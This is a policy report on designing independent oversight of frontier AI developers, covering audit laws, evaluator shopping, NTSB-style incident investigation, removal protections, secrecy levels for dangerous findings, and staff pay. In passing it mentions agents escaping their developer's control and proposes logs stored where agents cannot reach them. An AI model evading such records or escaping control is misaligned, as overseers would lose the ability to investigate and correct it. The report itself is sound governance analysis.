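Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act's computing and revenue thresholds match those of California's SB 53 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a covered developer follows its own published safety framework. The state's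 emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary.

EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflict of interest. But the developer still hires the auditor, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who owns no shares in the developer still wants to be hired again. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

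TechNet, an industry group, objected during the debate that the law would make private firms reach highly subjective conclusions, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The objection has merit because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company had followed a vaguely worded promise, and the company would prefer the more lenient auditor. The state could use the time before 2028 to publish audit standards and a list of firms it considers qualified.

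Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. Two bills from 2025 show what such a scheme might contain. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state, which would also have collected complaints about them. SB 813 in its original form would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in injury lawsuits.

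Legal protection of that kind would encourage developers to volunteer, but it could repeat a mistake made with credit ratings. Before 2008, banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a triple-A rating was worth paying for even if it was wrong. A certificate that protects a company in court could likewise be valuable even if it was wrong. If the state offers this protection, it should choose the certifier itself, and the protection should lapse if the developer withheld anything important.

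#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor after a bad report would break no law. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed it, but he argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

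#### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October. The bill's rules on evaluators are as important as its high bar for suspending a model, which got the most attention. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer, provided the amount didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), which is too slow for an attack like the one in July.

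Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that under Anthropic's draft bill evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce would have no power to set standards for them, even later. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Banks and rating agencies behaved this way before 2008. The draft's ban on paying for results wouldn't have stopped them, because Moody's didn't charge extra for a triple-A grade; it gave the grade to win the next deal.

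The draft would also override state laws on outside evaluation, including Illinois's. Anthropic had supported the Illinois law and sent representatives to its signing three months earlier.

Bullock still called the draft fairly reasonable, and it improves on the FRONTIER Act in places. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him praising its better access to information and its provision for auditors to work at a company continuously.

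Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. He said Anthropic was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator. He defended the need to go to court to suspend a model as a protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

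Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects most of it. His best objection is that the government's only source of information inside the company might be an evaluator the company had picked. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge with whatever that evaluator had noticed and chosen to report. Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis after the export controls in June, but it is a weak reason to let developers choose their own evaluators, because a government could do less harm by abusing that power than by abusing the power to ban a model.

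Amodei went further on 30 November and published an outline for legislation. Government agencies or licensed private firms would run compulsory tests, and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones, according to InfoCom. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm. The outline answers Bullock's complaint about licensing and much of the criticism about state laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models it considered unsafe. A licence shows that an evaluator is competent, but Congress would still have to decide who picks each company's evaluator and who pays.

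### How the NTSB investigates accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States, often sending a team within hours, as well as serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It has around 400 staff and a budget of roughly $145 million from Congress. The president nominates its five members for fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress originally attached the board to the Department of Transportation, but separated them in a 1974 law because the department's decisions could contribute to a crash.

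NTSB investigators first collect the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records, and interview witnesses. They invite the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to help establish the facts, because the company that built an engine understands it best. These organizations may not send lawyers or insurers. They can suggest conclusions in writing, but NTSB staff do the analysis alone. The board members then vote in public on the probable cause and on recommendations. The process usually takes one to two years.

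The NTSB can demand evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation it receives and must give reasons for any it refuses. Recipients, including the department, adopt about four in five recommendations.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB investigators found 15,214 cases in the FAA's own data of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other around the airport in just over three years. The FAA had not acted on this data. In March the NTSB recommended closing a helicopter route when certain runways were in use, and the Transportation Secretary agreed the same day. An investigator inside the FAA would have found it much harder to publish the number of close encounters.

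When a body can only make recommendations, they sometimes take decades to be adopted. After a train collision in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic systems to stop trains whose drivers missed a signal. Railways resisted the cost, and Congress didn't require the systems until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. The railways finished installing them in 2020. The NTSB's independence is also limited, as President Trump showed by dismissing its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

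#### Keeping testimony apart from blame

By law, nobody may use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collect, and prosecutors can run their own investigation. The ban makes sense because companies and their staff cooperate more readily if the final report can't decide a lawsuit against them. Investigations and lawsuits also have different purposes, since a court determines who broke a duty, while an investigator also has to find causes that were nobody's fault, such as a confusing chart.

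A confusing chart helped cause the crash of a TWA airliner near Washington in December 1974, which killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned only its own pilots.

The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. It removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty from the FAA, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

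An AI investigator could use both arrangements. After the July attack, the most useful witnesses were the OpenAI staff who had dealt with the June alarm. California is suing OpenAI, so the company's lawyers have good reason to keep those staff from talking. An investigator could promise that nobody would use their interviews to sue or fine them or their employer. Employees of any developer could report near misses in confidence, in addition to their company's duty to report incidents to the regulator.

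The protection should cover interviews and the investigator's conclusions, but not logs, emails or other records that existed before the investigation. Otherwise a company could hide embarrassing documents by handing them to the investigator. Some victims might still lose useful testimony. That seems acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but not for deliberate crimes or lying to the investigator.

An AI investigator would also need an equivalent of the flight recorder. The law could require developers to keep, for at least a year, complete records of what their agents did and said to each other, stored where the agents can't reach them. Investigators would need secure computers to rerun the model and see whether it repeated the behaviour. They could borrow specialists from a technical institute, except anyone who had tested or approved that model.

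The investigator should publish urgent recommendations within weeks, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision, because a report that took two years would describe a model that nobody used any more. The regulator should have to answer those recommendations within a few days instead of 90. A small permanent team could handle a few serious cases a year and study near misses the rest of the time. The law should let the investigator open a case when an agent escapes its developer's control, even if nobody has been hurt, because a threshold as high as California's would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face.

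## Writing independence and accountability into the law

Whichever template a government copies, the founding law has to specify who appoints the body's leaders, who can dismiss them and who can overrule them. These clauses get less attention than licences and stop orders, but they affect whether the leaders dare to use those powers against a large company or over the objections of an impatient minister.

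| Clause | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A minister chooses alone | A minister chooses from an expert panel's shortlist and the legislature confirms |
| Term | None, or one that ends with the government's | Six or seven years, not renewable |
| Removal | At will | Only for incapacity or serious misconduct, after a hearing |
| Money | A yearly grant | A levy, with limits in the statute |
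| Directions | Ministers may give any, in private | General policy only, in writing and published |
| Moves to or from a company | A promise to avoid conflicts | Sale of shares and paid waiting periods |
| Appeals | To a minister | To a court, with deadlines |

### How much the wording matters

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether clauses like these work, using 87 regulators of fields such as energy, medicines and financial markets in 17 Western European countries. They used each regulator's statute to score its legal independence. Independence in practice is harder to measure, so they estimated it from the careers of 321 chief executives, looking at how quickly chief executives were replaced and how often this happened within six months of a change of government.

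Legal independence had a modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence raised independence in practice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, raised it about twice as much.

The result is fragile. It appears only after adjusting for differences between countries, such as the rule of law and the number of parties that must agree before a government can act. Without those adjustments, the correlation is only 0.03. The effect is also not statistically significant if the window after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six. An obedient chief executive may keep the job for years, and this method would count that as independence. The study also did not measure independence from industry. Still, the clauses are worth writing, because a legislature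 can improve a statute much more easily than its country's respect for the law.

### Appointment and terms

Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, examined 175 regulators worldwide and found that the method of appointment did not fit well with the other signs of legal independence. One likely reason is that a parliament controlled by the minister's party will usually confirm the minister's choice. A shortlist from scientific academies would at least stop ministers from appointing unqualified friends.

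Renewal probably matters more. Hanretty and Koop studied cases in which European governments replaced regulators for political reasons, and in the largest group of cases the government declined to reappoint someone. Portugal did this to the head of its competition authority, who had quarrelled with ministers over his tough treatment of former state-owned utilities. A regulator who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid such quarrels.

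A single term of six or seven years removes that reason. A leader's technical knowledge of AI will be out of date well before the term ends, but the staff can supply current knowledge. The leader mainly needs the judgement and nerve to act on it.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, the removal clause has recently lost most of its value. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and a federal judge reinstated her under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners.

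On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it enforces a law against private parties. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, and Roberts counted all three as executive power.

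Justice Sonia Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the founders disagreed about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out both sides and concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause. The same would almost certainly apply to members of an AI body that could license, fine or halt developers. The Court did not settle whether the president can also directly dismiss more junior officials, who in an AI body could include the head of its testing laboratory.

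#### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she fights her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. By five votes to four, the justices upheld the governors' protection and required the president to give a governor notice and a hearing before dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They did not decide what reasons would justify a dismissal, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes.

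The exception depends on history, because the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a possible successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control. An AI body would have no such predecessor, even if it copied the Fed's bank examiners exactly. Congress could try to put AI oversight inside the Fed, but this might endanger the Fed's own protection. The dissenters complained that nobody knows how closely the Fed must resemble those early banks to keep that protection.

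#### A dismissal at the nuclear regulator

Even before the ruling, a removal clause did not protect Christopher Hanson's seat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trump appointed him in 2020, as NOTUS (2025) reported, and Biden later made him chairman. His latest term ran to 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). On 13 June 2025 he learned by email that he had been fired, effective immediately.

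The email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders "are rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that no earlier president had dismissed an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975. Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had signed an order that criticised the NRC for failing to approve reactors.

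The NRC replied that it had worked with fewer than five commissioners before and would do so again. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the dismissal has changed any decision, because it would mainly affect how the remaining commissioners think. But a commissioner who wants to reject a reactor now has to consider the risk of being dismissed too. The dissenters in *Slaughter* named the NRC among the agencies whose heads a president can now remove without cause, according to DLA Piper (2026).

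Even the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, warned that arbitrary dismissals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. AI developers could have the same problem if foreign customers believed that a safety approval depended on who was president.

### What is left of the independent commission

A commission can still be useful in the United States. Staggered terms keep some experience in the agency after each election, and a member who disagrees with a decision can publish a dissent. But the president can immediately dismiss that member, which removes the main argument for accepting a commission's slowness.

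According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a quorum, Senate confirmation of nominees, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. It can also set general procedures for making rules and deciding cases, which the Court has never questioned. These tools mostly make it harder for an agency to act. That would suit a president who wants the AI body to do nothing, since dismissing a few members could leave it without a quorum.

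The voting rules should therefore differ by decision. One official could issue a short stop order, while weakening a safety rule or lifting a long suspension would need a supermajority. If the body lost its quorum, its existing rules would remain in force and its senior career official could still issue short stop orders.

Congress should also plan for courts to strike down any removal clause it writes. The Supreme Court normally deletes the invalid clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. So Congress might grant a strong power to an independent official and find a year later that the president controls it. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in his concurring opinion whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it expected this result. Congress would then need a new law to take the power back, and the president could veto it.

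An expiry date avoids the veto, because the power lapses unless Congress renews it. But every renewal gives companies a chance to bargain, as drug companies do when Congress renews the FDA's fees. It makes sense to put an expiry date on the most dangerous powers, such as banning a model for a long time, and to make the duties to test and publish permanent.

### Is a private board safer?

Thomas prefers a private board because the president could not dismiss its governors, although a government agency would have to approve their rules. But the governors may be less secure than he assumes. The board that oversees American auditors is also legally a private non-profit, yet in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers. Thomas reduces this risk by letting his board elect new governors, subject only to the agency's veto. For the initial governors, he suggests that Congress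 name them in the statute or set up a selection committee that includes political representatives. Either method would help a developer argue in court that the governors are government officers whom the president must be able to remove.

*Slaughter* does not decide whether a private board would be outside the president's control. Roberts was writing about agencies, and noted that Congress has also chartered bodies with no government power, such as the Boy Scouts. But his test depends on what a body does, so the more orders a private board gives developers, the more it resembles an agency and the weaker its claim to independence from the president. A private board is therefore well suited to testing and publishing, but it is a doubtful choice for imposing penalties or issuing stop orders.

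Congress could also put the testing in an office of its own. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and contrasted law enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is an example. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term.

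A similar office could examine frontier models and publish its warnings even if the White House disliked them. It could not order a developer to do anything, and a routine power to demand unreleased models might count as enforcement. Congressional committees could issue subpoenas on its behalf, though this would be slow. But the president could not rename it, redirect it or replace its director, as officials did with the Commerce Department's AI centre.

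### The position of a British regulator

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for limiting a minister's power to dismiss someone, so Parliament can protect a regulator's head from dismissal with a single sentence in a statute. For example, the Treasury appoints the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority for five years and can dismiss them only on grounds such as incapacity or serious misconduct.

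The same freedom makes the protection easy to repeal, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the law it wants. Hanretty and Koop explain that British statutes also tend to give ministers broad reserve powers that nobody expects them to use often. A public body can therefore look less independent in law than it is in practice.

Ministers can also remove regulators without using a legal power. After Labour won the 1997 election, it declined to reappoint several regulators. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from ministers who wanted the authority to pay more attention to economic growth. His interim replacement had once run Amazon's British business. The law founding a British AI body could require a minister who wants a regulator to resign to give written reasons to a parliamentary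 committee before the regulator leaves. This would not protect every regulator, but it would make quiet removals more embarrassing for ministers.

### Money, directions and appeals

A levy protects a regulator only if the regulator's leaders want to spend the money. America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, which the Supreme Court ruled lawful in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, told the Fed that he would not take the next instalment. A law for an AI body should therefore require it to collect a minimum amount and spend it on named tasks, such as testing and inspection. The body could not then tell a company or a member of Congress that it had no money for a test the law required.

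The clause on directions should allow ministers to give directions on policy but not on individual cases. A minister may reasonably ask the body to give more attention to biological weapons, but should not be able to ask it to clear a particular company's model. An American executive order required independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's and submit to White House cost-benefit review. AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomed the review because these agencies have often been weak at economic analysis, though it also sees value in a buffer against daily political pressure.

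After *Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to forbid the president from directing individual cases. It could still require officials to record any contact from the White House about a pending case and publish the record when the case closes. A president might claim that these conversations are privileged, but a dispute over that claim would at least reveal that they took place.

The law should set a clear standard for appeals, and British law offers two useful models. A tribunal can reconsider a Financial Conduct Authority penalty from the beginning, but merger decisions are reviewed only for legality and basic rationality. A fresh hearing suits a large fine or a ban lasting months. For a short stop order, judges should ask only whether the body had reasonable grounds, because they don't have time to rerun tests on a frontier model.

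In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission must go before a jury to seek civil fines for fraud. An American AI body that imposed its own fines would probably face the same objection, so the law should let it bring cases directly in court.

### Moving between regulator and company

Limits on staff moving between the regulator and industry have to take into account that a handful of companies employ most of the people who can do this work. Thomas would borrow company staff for the committees that draft technical rules. This keeps a regulator up to date, but borrowed staff expect to return to the same managers. They should therefore explain techniques and comment on drafts, but leave the final wording to permanent staff. They should never see confidential material from their employer's rivals.

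New recruits from a developer should sell their shares before starting. Shares that do not trade on a stock exchange are harder to sell, so an independent trustee could hold them until a sale is possible, and the recruit would take no part in decisions about the company during that time. American officials who must sell investments can postpone the tax on their gains, and the same treatment would make recruitment easier. Everyone hired from a developer should also not work on that developer's cases for two years, even after selling their shares.

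Staff who leave to work for developers pose a greater risk, because an inspector may go easy on a developer long before applying for a job there. American law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they recently examined. An AI body could adopt the same ban, extend it to two years for its leaders, and pay part of the salary of former staff while it lasts. A lifetime ban would be easier to defend in public but would deter almost everyone worth hiring. The body should also require staff to tell it as soon as they begin discussing a job with a developer, and take them off work involving that developer the same day.

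### Who checks the oversight body

A body protected from ministers still has to explain its actions to others. Reporting to a legislature does not seem to conflict with independence. Hanretty and Koop found that the duty to report to legislators was another item that did not fit their measure of legal independence, so there was no clear pattern of more independent regulators reporting less.

Legislators can ask why the body made a choice, but few have time to check the answer. The law should require the body to give them the same facts every quarter: which developers it inspected, how many serious findings remain open, what it asked for and did not receive, and which requests came from ministers. A committee can then compare quarters instead of relying on a polished annual report.

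Courts check whether the body exceeded its powers or treated a company unfairly, but they are much less help when it does too little. A developer can appeal against a stop order immediately, while people who might be harmed by a dangerous release usually cannot bring a case. American courts also normally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. This gives a cautious regulator a reason to prefer inaction. One remedy is to require the body to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a staff recommendation to act against a model.

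A public auditor can look at what happens between such decisions. Britain's National Audit Office or America's Government Accountability Office could check whether inspections took place on time, whether staff followed up findings, and whether some developers got easier treatment, though it would not retest models. The auditor should work for the legislature rather than the executive. Inspectors general inside the American executive are useful, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

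Public-records laws let journalists and researchers ask questions legislators haven't thought of. These laws usually exempt trade secrets and national security, which could cover nearly everything an AI body does. The founding law should therefore list documents the body must publish without a request, including its test methods, its agreements with developers, its staff's declarations of interest and its reasons for decisions. Publishing agreements matters because a letter or phone call can otherwise replace a formal decision, as in the settlement over Anthropic's Fable 5.

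### Findings too dangerous to publish

The body will have to keep some evidence secret, such as a transcript in which a model guides a beginner through making a virus. But secrecy can also protect a developer with an embarrassing fault or a minister who ignored a warning.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, offers the most useful design for this problem. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote it in response to the plans for an AI version of FINRA. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the national standards institute on AI. The three point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national-security asset. An AI regulator would produce such information regularly, and its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a major target for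 spies.

They propose setting three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. The table applies these levels to the virus example.

| Level | Who might see it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | Everyone | The danger rating, the test date and any restrictions on the model |
| Confidential finding | The developer and the oversight body | Which safeguards failed and how |
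| Classified detail | Officials with security clearance | The virus and the steps the model gave |

This is a good start, but the article leaves open who would assign a finding to a level and when it could move to a lower one. If the agency decides alone, an administration could hide an awkward result by classifying it. The statute should require written reasons for each classified finding, an expiry date, and review by someone outside the body, such as a retired judge with clearance. A small legislative committee with clearance should see everything within a few days. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and the intelligence committees in Congress already handle more sensitive material than most AI test results.

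The public rating also needs care, because a terrorist could pick out a dangerous model from a label that rates it excellent at biology. The body could delay the rating while the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access, but only for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. After that, the model's users and people who live near them have a right to know that a serious problem existed.

The middle level is the easiest to abuse, because it protects the developer's reputation as well as public safety. A confidential finding should become public once the fault is fixed, or after a year if the fault remains and publication would not help an attacker. The annual count of findings at each level should always be public.

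#### Separate money for standards and testing

Nguyen and colleagues would also divide the work by who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry could fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, for its classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

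Keeping AI companies from influencing the definition of "safe" is sensible, as the record of the credit-rating agencies before 2008 suggests. But a compulsory levy on those companies should be allowed to pay for standards, because a levy they cannot refuse, reduce or attach conditions to is much less dangerous than a donation. A strict ban on their money would exclude even this levy and leave standards dependent on yearly government grants or on foundations.

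Industry funding for evaluation tools is riskier than the article suggests, because evaluators can measure only what their tools allow. The oversight body should be able to specify the tools, inspect their code, and build its own where the shared ones are inadequate.

The proposal would also tie multi-year funding to model access, including access to models used only inside a company, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either one. Under voluntary testing, access is weaker because it depends on confidentiality agreements and each new release. A contract could set up this arrangement quickly, but it would still break under the kind of pressure that made Britain's institute lose 17 days of access, so a statute should replace the contract as soon as possible.

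They want a small group of intelligence staff with clearance to advise on threats but not write the tests. That limit is sensible because the National Security Agency has its own interest in hacking. They also recommend certifying a developer's procedures and monitoring rather than one model on one day, and stating that early results are provisional. Both would be more accurate than a permanent safety label, though a model that fails its tests should not be approved because its developer's paperwork is good.

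### Early signs of failure

An oversight body's independence usually weakens before anyone breaks a law. Most of the warning signs have an innocent explanation, so a legislature should worry when several appear together or when one persists.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The head leaves within six months of a change of government | The term happened to end then |
| A senior post stays empty for half a year | Few qualified people applied |
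| Regular reports arrive late or stop | Staff are dealing with an emergency |
| Managers begin reporting informally to a political office | Ministers need urgent technical advice |
| Serious findings stay open past their deadline | The repair is technically difficult |
| A growing share of findings becomes secret | Models have become more dangerous |
| Several inspectors join companies they examined | The companies pay far more |
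| The body never rules against the government's wishes or a leading developer | Everyone has complied |

The public auditor should collect these facts and send them to the legislature every quarter, with the body's explanation of each one. Otherwise legislators may notice a problem only after the body's public reports have stopped, as happened with the American AI centre.

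## Staffing, pay and budget with a worked example

Several of these warning signs, such as senior posts that stay empty and inspectors who leave to work for developers, depend partly on pay. An oversight body needs people who could work at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it will almost never match what those companies offer.

### What technical staff earn

| Employer | Typical technical post | Yearly pay | In dollars |
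|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | $86,000–$193,000 |
| US centre (CAISI) | AI research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | the same |
| EU AI Office | Technology specialist on a contract | about €50,000–€75,000, lightly taxed, plus allowances | about $60,000–$90,000 |
| FINRA | Experienced software or data specialist | about $100,000–$250,000 | the same |
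| Frontier developers | Research engineer | about $300,000–$600,000, plus shares | the same |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, and are converted at $1.33 to the pound. The CAISI figures come from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). The other three rows are approximate and reflect pay in 2025.

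The British and American governments pay almost the same maximum salary. The American maximum is the legal ceiling on ordinary federal salaries, which was $195,200 when NIST (2025) advertised a similar job two months earlier. The British institute's most senior researchers receive £145,000, made up of a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, which comes to about £21,600 a year. If the contribution were calculated on the whole salary, it would be about £42,000.

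The institute can therefore announce a rise in base salary that barely benefits staff. In an earlier advertisement, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, the base salary for the most junior grade was £35,720. By September 2026 it was £39,850, but the total was still £65,000 to £75,000 because the allowance had shrunk by the same amount. Only the pension improved, by about £1,200 a year.

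Comparing salaries alone understates the pay gap with developers, because much of what developers pay is in shares. In late 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would run its work on catastrophic risks. According to figures shown to investors, its average share award that year was about $1.5 million per employee. Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer. He gives no source, but the figure is plausible for what a developer pays.

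Thomas's figure is less convincing as an estimate of what a public body has to pay. The British institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though its top salary is about a fifth of that. It also offers them unreleased models to study, freedom to publish, and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office. The 17 days without access to new models therefore threatened recruitment as well as testing.

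Keeping these people may be harder than attracting them. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director. Several of the institute's staff have taken sick leave because of stress, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The Financial Times's sources blamed a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about where the technology is going. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff and recommend that the institute not fund research or lead the use of AI in public services.

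### Ways round civil-service pay

#### Special hiring powers

Ordinary government hiring is slow, and the jobs pay badly. In 2024 the British institute raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute wanted some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who had firm expectations about how an employer would recruit them. The institute now pays researchers outside the civil service's usual scale for technical staff and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts.

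Security clearance rules limit that last freedom. Clearance for secret work usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved from California may therefore be unable to see the intelligence that explains why a test matters. The body should plan for a mix of cleared and uncleared staff from the beginning.

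CAISI uses "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants. This speeds up hiring but also makes it easier for a manager to choose a friend or political ally. Requiring a short written reason for each appointment, which the public auditor could read, would discourage such favoritism without bringing back the full procedure.

For one cyber post, NIST required candidates to already hold a top-secret clearance. This excludes most people at AI companies and favours those who have worked for the intelligence agencies or their contractors. They may be excellent hackers, but a team made up entirely of them would see models much as the National Security Agency does.

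#### Fixed terms

The same notice offers an appointment that the centre can extend to four years. Fixed terms suit researchers who want to work in government for a while without giving up their careers. But, as at the IAEA, people near the end of a contract start thinking about their next job.

The notice also mentions a possible one-year trial period. Employment then ends automatically unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest. An evaluator who will soon need that certification has a reason to soften an awkward finding. The founding law should let technical managers confirm appointments based on the quality of the employee's work and keep political staff out of the decision.

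#### Secondment

A government can also bring in experts without hiring them permanently. ExecutiveGov reported in December 2025 that CAISI would recruit outside experts through hiring, guest researcher positions and collaborations with non-profits. OpenAI proposes "temporary tours of duty" for experienced AI researchers, and hiring powers like those Congress gave the Commerce Department to run its semiconductor subsidies.

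Borrowed staff cost the body little because somebody else often pays them, but that also creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is most obvious with staff on loan from a developer. It is milder with staff from a non-profit, though an evaluator might write a test that the non-profit later sells or performs.

Even permanent recruits from a developer can cause trouble. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reported that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The department gave the job to Chris Fall instead.

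Burns's career was already known when the department chose him. If the law had specified which past jobs disqualified a candidate, and which required only selling shares and recusal from some cases, officials could have settled the matter before he started. Without such rules, people can cite "ties to a developer" as a pretext as well as a sincere objection.

#### A private legal form

Thomas accepts that Congress could give a government agency nearly every advantage of a private regulator. But he doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, though it has repeatedly set up private bodies that decide their own salaries. FINRA's chief executive earns about $3 million a year.

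Politics can still affect pay at a private body. The chair of the PCAOB earned about $673,000 before the 52% cut of January 2026. High salaries also give any developer that dislikes the regulator an easy way to criticize it. A private form makes sense if Congress has other reasons to want one, such as protecting a testing body from the president. Choosing it only to pay more would weaken public accountability in order to raise perhaps 20 salaries.

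### How many people the work needs

The following example is illustrative, and a reader can replace any of its assumptions:

- developers submit 30 releases a year for review;
- each review takes 30 days;
- each review needs 20 evaluators, for example six each on hacking, biology and loss of control, and two to coordinate;
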